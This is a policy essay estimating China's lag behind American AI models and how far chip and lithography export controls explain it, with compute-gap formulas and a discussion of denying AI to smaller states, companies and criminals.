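Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into a capabilities index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The figures run to about the end of 2025.

For 2026, the nearest equivalent compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a fair guide to China's position because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months and the average gap at eight index points. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's figures, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The two measures can differ because progress comes in jumps. When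 an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens the same day, while the lag in months has only begun to grow.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely", while Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American lead at six to nine months. The report compares scores, whereas Wang measures the lead in time, and models released six months apart can have similar scores, especially on tests where both score near the maximum.

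### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, came closer to the American leaders than V4 had. Moonshot claimed performance approaching that of Anthropic's Fable, according to *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the model could narrow the American lead to weeks. An independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gave this some support. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reported that K3 scored three points below Fable 5, at about a fifth of the cost.

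K3 compared less well with American models in tests of hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two of them. In one, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the other, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven.

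The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, and ordinary customers cannot switch them off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap in what the public can use is therefore smaller than the gap in the test scores.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's unevenness. That is plausible, because a company collecting answers from the public versions of American models would get good answers about programming or science but refusals when it asked for attack code. No one has shown that this happened, and Moonshot may just have put less effort into computer security.

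Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach the level of a proprietary American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). By then better American models were on sale, and K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 had been three points behind Fable 5. Unless Artificial Analysis changed its scoring between the two releases, Moonshot lost ground even though its model improved.

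### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons use released models. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between American and Chinese laboratories is probably larger than the gap between their products. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A model that OpenAI cancels does not appear on CAISI's chart, although the company's researchers may have learned a great deal from building it.

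US and Chinese companies both have unreleased models, which outsiders cannot compare, and public estimates of China's lag cover only released ones. The gap between released models matters to consumers and businesses, but unreleased models matter more for AI research or for a government with access to a company's best systems.

### Why a sevenfold gap gives a lag of months

Suppose a Chinese developer always has a seventh of its American rival's compute. Both add chips at the same rate, and both use the latest methods. What counts is effective compute, meaning the quantity of calculation multiplied by how much the methods get out of it. The follower catches up with the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown sevenfold:

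lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain in efficiency)

Compute has grown 3.3-fold a year. For efficiency, *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the calculation needed for a given result in language models halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. This gives:

log(7) ÷ log(3.3 × 2.8) ≈ 0.88 years, or about 10 months

The efficiency estimate ranges from five to 14 months for each halving, so the lag could be anywhere from eight to 13 months. The gap between individual companies may also be smaller than the gap between countries. Parrack puts one leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one, which by the formula is a lag of about seven months. A follower that never bought another chip would take much longer to catch up, because only efficiency gains would help it.

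The measured lags of four to eight months are at or below what the formula gives. The gap in compute could therefore explain the whole lag, without any difference in talent or an earlier start. That doesn't prove compute is the cause, since the formula leaves out all other differences between the two countries.

The calculated lag doesn't account for copying. A follower that could copy a finished training recipe would need compute only for the final training run, perhaps a fifth of the usual total, and that saving would offset most of a sevenfold disadvantage. Real followers save less because they have to adapt the recipe and American companies keep parts of it secret. But published methods, downloadable models and distillation all reduce the compute a follower needs, and they probably explain why the measured lag is shorter than the calculated one.

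Because the formula uses the logarithm of the American advantage, even a large increase in that advantage adds little to the lag. If Washington doubled the advantage from seven to 14 times, the lag would grow by less than four months. A rise from seven to nine, the ratio Parrack uses, would add about six weeks. Nobody could detect a six-week change in a series that has swung between four and 14 months since 2023.

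### Other reasons China might be behind

American companies have more money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, according to Brookings, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Both are among their country's largest spenders, and Microsoft's total is about 4.5 times Alibaba's planned yearly average. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Wang also points to talent and the American revenue that pays for it.

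These explanations lead one to expect different things:

| Main cause | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Chip controls | The lag grows as old stockpiles age, and companies with chips abroad do better than those without |
| Money | Rich companies such as Alibaba beat start-ups, and poorly funded developers elsewhere also fall behind |
| Talent | Chinese models do worse than American ones trained with the same compute |
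| Later start | The lag shrinks steadily |

Unlike the other factors, distillation shortens the lag. A company that relied on it heavily would follow the leader closely but seldom overtake, and would be weakest where the leader's answers are hardest to get. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, which fits this pattern, as do K3's results on hacking. But China never having led is also consistent with almost any other explanation of the lag.

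A shortage of talent is a poor explanation for China's lag. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 scored 137 on Epoch AI's index after about 3.4 × 10²⁴ training operations. Grok 3, from the American company xAI, scored 139 at around the same time after an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶, about a hundred times as many. Chinese engineers seem to get at least as much out of their chips as some of their American rivals. But efficiency is easier when following someone else's path, and a shortage of researchers could still leave China with fewer original ideas.

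Wang notes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they can use far more compute there. If so, talent and compute are not separate causes of China's lag, because controls that keep chips out of China also give some of its best engineers a reason to leave.

A later start does not explain much either, as neither Epoch AI nor CAISI describes the lag as shrinking steadily. The evidence on money is mixed. Alibaba is rich and used perhaps three and a half times as much compute for Qwen3-Max as Moonshot did for its much cheaper Kimi K2 Thinking, but both models scored about 145 in the autumn of 2025. On the other hand, the French company Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, and its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135, slightly below what DeepSeek had achieved two months earlier. Unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips is therefore not enough to keep up with the Americans.

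### What the companies' own difficulties show

The most direct evidence comes from Chinese developers who say they lack chips. DeepSeek's engineers blamed policy and regulation for the small size of their cluster, and the company later cited a shortage of high-end compute when it priced V4-Pro far above V4-Flash. These statements are somewhat credible, because a company gains little by telling customers it lacks capacity. But American companies are short of chips too. A complaint about scarcity shows that a developer would like more chips at today's price, but not how many it would have bought without the controls.

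DeepSeek's low prices don't rule out a chip shortage, though a shortage might be expected to raise them. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable, on five of seven tests. But DeepSeek has designed its models to need little computation, and a company can ration a cheap service by making users wait or limiting how much they send. V4 Pro's weights are also public, so other providers can run it on better chips, as CAISI did with Nvidia's H200 and B200, and DeepSeek's price partly reflects what those providers could charge.

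The delays at several Chinese companies in late 2026 came too soon after the remote-access rule to be good evidence of its effect. Gavekal Technologies' *Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from that rule, American action against distillation and weak revenue at the same time. Brookings attributes the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, to both export controls and limited capital. An outsider cannot easily separate these causes, because a company with few chips serves fewer customers, earns less and so has less to spend on chips.

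An econometric study would normally compare China's lag before and after the controls. The New York Fed study that Triolo cites used a similar approach to estimate American suppliers' losses, but that approach is hard to apply to Chinese models. Epoch AI's lag series starts in 2023, after the first rule. China has only a handful of leading developers, and for the first year they could buy H800s, which were nearly as good as the banned chips. Their stockpiles would then have delayed the effect until 2025 or 2026, when distillation and reasoning models were also changing the competition.

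A better test would compare Chinese developers that had large stocks of Nvidia chips or leased chips abroad with those that had neither. If the first group pulled ahead after October 2023, with similar money and staff, that would be good evidence that chips made the difference. This comparison is hard to make because Chinese companies have strong reasons to hide which chips they own, particularly smuggled ones.

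### How far behind China would be without the controls

Rough calculations can still put some limits on how much of the lag the controls explain. Suppose China had bought and made the same number of chips, but of the average quality used elsewhere. Its share of world compute would rise from 10 to 18 percent, and the American share would fall to about 66 percent. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 3.6 to one instead of seven to one. The formula then gives a lag of about seven months instead of ten, so worse chips would account for three to four months of the lag.

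That overstates the effect of the controls in one respect, since better chips cost more. If Chinese companies had instead spent the same money on H100s, the almost $18 billion that went on H20s would have bought about 720,000 of them at an illustrative $25,000 each. China would have gained about 500,000 H100e more than the H20s provided, raising its total at the end of 2025 by about a quarter. The American advantage would have fallen to about 5.5 to one, and the lag would have shrunk by little more than a month.

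Both calculations probably leave out the largest effect: Chinese companies might have bought many more chips if they could have had the best ones. ByteDance and Alibaba were willing to lease clusters abroad and pay for restricted hardware, so they had money they would have spent at home. If unrestricted purchases had cut the American advantage to two to one, the formula would give a lag of under four months, and the controls would account for more than six months. But a ratio that low is hard to believe when American companies spend several times as much. A reasonable guess is that the controls have added one to five months to the lag. The lower half of that range is more likely if copying makes compute matter less than the formula assumes.

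The calculation also assumes that Chinese factories would have been no better without the controls on machines. If SMIC had EUV machines, as in AI Frontiers' alternative history, China would gain far more compute than it would from any change in the H20's design. Most of that gain would build up slowly, so the lag measured in 2026 may reflect only a small part of the machine controls' eventual effect.

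### Where compute counts for more

A developer that catches up with a leading model still needs chips for every copy it runs. The capacity required grows roughly in proportion to the number of users, so serving ten times as many at the same quality takes about ten times the capacity. Chinese developers' small revenue is consistent with being unable to serve many paying customers, but low prices and domestic competition would have the same effect.

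Software agents, which work on a task for hours with little supervision, increase the demand further. They also let a weaker model make up for its faults by trying again. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, and the best American model in seven out of ten. If K3's attempts were independent, it would need about 11 to have the same 70 percent chance of at least one success:

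1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. A country with the weaker model therefore needs much more compute to do the same work, and China has much less compute. The gap in what the two countries can do with agents may be far larger than either the seven-to-one ratio or the eight-month lag alone suggests.

Parrack makes a related argument about the number of AI workers each country could employ. He starts from a nine-to-one advantage and supposes that China puts half its compute into research. If an American laboratory matched that amount, and the rest of American compute went to running AI for the economy and the armed forces, the United States would have 17 times as much left over for this as China:

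(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

The figure is the best case for the United States. It treats American compute as a single pool that someone could direct, but several competing companies own most of it and each pays for its own research. If three laboratories each matched China's effort, the ratio would fall to 15. Additional agents are also worth less once the useful jobs run out, and a government can reserve its chips for the tasks it cares about most, such as looking for weaknesses in a power grid, which doesn't require millions of agents.

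Compute may matter most where AI does AI research. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but they can't speed up everything, because some experiments depend on the results of others. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute might progress 1.9 times as fast, so research speed would rise roughly with the square root of compute. If that advantage lasted, the leader would pull further ahead each year instead of staying a fixed number of months in front.

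The measured lag has not yet widened in that way. AI may have contributed too little to research until recently for the effect to appear, or the leaders may be keeping the gains in models they haven't released. Copying could also be offsetting those gains. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of an American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights or training secrets, and that the laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state.

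## What this case can say about denying AI to other actors

China has responded to the controls by buying, smuggling, renting and making chips. Few other actors could do all four, so a smaller state, a company or a criminal group has fewer ways around a control. But most of them also want less computing power than China does, and withholding it works best against actors that need a lot of it.

### How other actors compare

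| | China | A rich smaller state | A company | A criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Possibly billions | Millions to tens of billions | Usually far less |
| Engineers | Many, some among the world's best | Few, but it can hire abroad | As many as it can pay | Few |
| Chip industry | Huawei, SMIC, CXMT | Usually none | At most its own designs, made by others | None |
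| Protection at home | Trade in controlled chips is legal | It makes its own laws | Courts and regulators can reach it | Police can arrest its members |
| Chips needed | 100,000 or more to rival the leaders | A few thousand for a good national model | Depends on the product | A dozen or so to run a finished model |

Most actors now cannot afford to work at the frontier of AI, regardless of US policy. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

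A rich smaller state could pay part of such a bill, but it has no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to supply it if Washington refuses. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, discussed the United Arab Emirates on the 80,000 Hours podcast, after reports that the country would get hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips. Companies argued that China would make the sale if the United States did not, and Toner replied that China couldn't supply the chips. Huawei can't make enough even for its Chinese customers, which supports her view. Washington can therefore keep such a state from building a giant cluster. It would have much more trouble preventing the state from training something like DeepSeek-V3, which took 2,048 chips, fewer than smugglers have sold in a single order.

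A company without a protective government is more exposed to export controls. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve the company. Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the same list, still has a large home market.

Chip controls do little to stop criminals, even though criminals have the least money and no legal protection, because they don't need to train anything. The best downloadable models are about a terabyte in size, which would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, and Chinese resellers have handled orders of 200 or 300 H100s. Chip controls also don't stop anyone from running a released model on rented or older hardware.

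### Where China is a hard case and where it is an easy one

China is a hard target because it can endure a shortage for years while it builds substitutes. It can also retaliate against new US controls by withholding rare earths. No company or gang could do that, and very few states could.

In other respects, conditions for the controls were unusually good. A few companies in the United States and friendly countries make the main inputs, and a leading developer needs so many chips that smuggling a few thousand makes little difference.

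Washington also had the fairly modest goal of staying ahead of China, and a lead can survive smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates. The same amount of smuggling would defeat a policy meant to keep a rival from having any chips at all.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. Their claim is too strong for the largest training runs, since China still has no substitute for an EUV machine. But it is right about running a finished model, which is all that most of the actors people worry about would need to do.

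### The newest capability and a fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A government with a "frontier target" cares about whoever has the most advanced systems, while one with a "fixed-capability target" wants to keep people from gaining a particular ability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage. Frontier systems keep getting more expensive, but any given ability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this falling cost to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

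*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare a developer whose spending on compute grows 3.6-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The measure of performance is their AI models' prediction error, which falls more and more slowly as compute grows. On the paper's estimates, the big spender's advantage grows for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older estimate of how error falls, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

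A later paper by the same group, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proves that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. On a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, the gap always closes eventually. On a measure without one, it generally closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

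One pair of models can do both. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, any mistake ruins it, and the leader's model gets 0.1 percent of steps wrong while the follower's gets 1 percent wrong. The longest task each can finish half the time is:

steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate

Leader: 0.69 ÷ 0.001 = 690 steps

Follower: 0.69 ÷ 0.01 = 69 steps

If both then cut their errors tenfold, the gap in single-step accuracy shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, but the gap in task length grows from about 620 steps to 6,200.

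Controls on compute can therefore preserve a lead in long, complicated work, but they only delay a rival's ability to do short tasks reliably. Fogelson and colleagues class many dangerous abilities as short tasks, such as reproducing a known software flaw or guiding a novice through part of a weapons project. Other aspects of misuse, including how many targets an attacker can hit and how quickly, have no obvious ceiling. Their result also describes the very long run, and a gap that must eventually close can still widen for years first.

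### How long a tenfold disadvantage lasts

Suppose a leader has just reached some capability, and the compute needed to reach it falls threefold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold. It falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two, so the wait is slightly more than two years:

delay = log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

This assumes that the follower never adds a chip, learns every new method as soon as the leader does, and gains as much from those methods in a small training run as the leader does in a large one. It also assumes that the follower copies nothing from the leader's models and that the capability stays fixed. If the follower's chip stock instead stays at a tenth of the leader's, and the leader's grows 3.3-fold a year, the delay falls to about a year.

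The threefold rate is a common estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three figures, from different sources, that all come to between three- and fourfold a year. Other estimates are very different:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold, and includes the training that follows pre-training.
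- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the cheapest model to reach each level of performance between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60-fold.

The delay for a follower with a fixed tenth of the compute changes accordingly:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
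| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest leaves out improvements in training data, while the highest includes what followers gain by learning from stronger models, known as distillation. In one early case, according to Epoch AI, distillation preserved 97 percent of a model's ability with 3 percent of the compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could do that immediately. The faster rates are therefore more relevant to denial, unless the leader can prevent followers from obtaining its models' answers.

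Small actors may progress more slowly than these averages suggest. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny training run and by a factor of 26 in a run 30 times as large. If many improvements work like this, an actor with little compute gains less from the same published method, and the delay is longer.

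China's measured lag of four to eight months is much shorter than 2.1 years. Much of the difference comes from the assumptions behind the 2.1-year figure, which need correcting because China has about a seventh of American compute and keeps adding chips. With both corrections, an eight-month lag implies that the compute needed falls about 5.6-fold a year, well within Epoch AI's range. A four-month lag would imply a fall of about 100-fold a year, which is hard to believe. But the national compute ratio may be the wrong one to use. If the ratio between leading laboratories is 3.5 to one, as Parrack estimates, a four-month lag requires only a 13-fold fall a year, and copying would reduce that further.

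### Using the delay

Even a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and help power and water companies rework their security. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders in AI can use their better models for defence, such as finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even when better models bring little further benefit, a leader with more chips can run more copies of its defensive tools.

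The best American models were far better than Kimi K3 at turning known browser flaws into attacks. This suggests that in 2026, defenders with access to the American models had some time before anyone could download a model that could do the same.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may take years to replace its old computers. The controls have probably added one to five months to China's lag, which would make little difference to a programme that takes three years. Better forecasting could help more, because if tests show a year in advance that models are approaching a dangerous ability, governments can start work on defences before any model has it.

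Some dangers may have no adequate defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed. They suggest that governments would have to restrict such capabilities directly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions, because restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

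Governments may also waste the time they gain from export controls. Kapoor and Narayanan favour building up defences but call the American record on it underwhelming. Defences require Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities to act. A president can impose an export control alone, which makes it a tempting substitute.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) raises a different worry, that governments chasing a lead will remove safety rules and push their rivals to do the same. Abiri thinks this isn't worth it because leads disappear quickly, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. That figure is weak evidence because scores bunch together near a test's maximum. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it, and an eight-month lead is short enough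 to make a government nervous about anything that slows its companies down.

A lead can also leave room for caution. OpenAI's forced pauses in 2026, for example, did not put China ahead. But an American company that pauses still risks losing to another American company, and chip controls on China do nothing to prevent that.

It is unclear whether the controls made China race harder to build the most powerful AI. Beijing has put more money into chips since 2022, but it also turned away most of the H200s it could have bought in 2026. A government trying to get there as fast as possible would probably have taken them. Beijing seems to have cared more about not depending on American suppliers.

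### If transformative AI comes soon, and if it does not

A temporary lead is worth most if AI is about to transform research, the economy and warfare. Being a few months ahead then could matter more than any later effect on the chip market. If the transformation is decades away, China has time to replace what the United States withholds, and the United States may be left with lost sales and a stronger competitor.

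In February 2026, Brookings argued that strict controls made sense if superintelligence was close, but that progress had reached a plateau and the controls should be loosened. The first part of that argument is sound, but the claimed plateau did not last. Two months later, CAISI's tests put OpenAI's newest model far above the level GPT-5 had reached the previous August. Fast progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, but it removes the main reason Brookings gave for loosening the controls.

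The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a conflict. Its May 2026 essay notes that the United States did not make Iran surrender despite having better chips, aircraft and intelligence. It also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain power by using a technology throughout their economies, not by inventing it first. Ding may be right, but his point does not clearly favour selling chips, because using AI throughout an economy takes a great deal of compute, and the American lead is larger in compute than in models.

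The essay has firmer evidence on substitution. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking equipment rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. Since December 2025, Chinese factories that want approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. If this substitution continues for ten years, the United States will have much less left to withhold.

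The case for controlling chips or the machines that make them depends partly on when one expects transformative AI. A ban on chip sales can have an effect within a year or two, once stockpiles age, so it suits someone who expects transformative AI soon. Controls on machines take longer to have an effect, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography until after 2030. Someone who expects transformative AI in the early 2030s could therefore reasonably support selling China some chips while refusing to sell it the machines. That position would be hard to defend only if China were about to replace the machines with its own.

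### Whether governments are losing their hold on compute

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that cheaper and more decentralised training would make compute "somewhat less governable" each year, and Ansari quotes the passage in support of the same view. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) sets out the evidence in the most detail and asks whether governments could still halt dangerous AI development if they decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to have that ability.

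Several trends suggest that denying AI to other actors would not work. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, although most computing power is still in large American data centres. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers are also learning to train one model across many small, distant clusters, which would be harder to find than one large one. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to another government that every copy has been deleted.

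The evidence on training on scattered hardware is still limited. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues (2025) call progress since early 2024 impressive but don't know how far it will go. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model post-trained this way, seems to perform worse than the model it started from, though the method may not be the cause. Kryś and colleagues add that governments may not need to intervene if such models stay well behind the frontier and defences are ready.

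Falling requirements also undermine any fixed legal limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a set size, and mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible starting point. At a threefold fall each year, the limit would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years to block the same capability:

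10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

That is a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given test result with less compute. Officials would then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as a reason not to rely on denial at all. They accept chip export controls as a modest measure but think denial can keep a dangerous ability from the public for a few months at most. To do better, governments would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps limit where researchers can work. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the system. Barnett, by contrast, wants governments to act early because nobody can identify the point at which control becomes impossible, so waiting for clear evidence could mean waiting too long. But that argument gives governments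 no way to tell when they have done enough or when it is already too late.

Barnett's strongest evidence on the other side is that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, and that new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. Governments can therefore track new chips far more easily than chips already sold. Together with the rising cost of frontier models, this gives them fairly firm control over who can build the most advanced systems, though their control over any particular capability weakens every year after a developer first achieves it.
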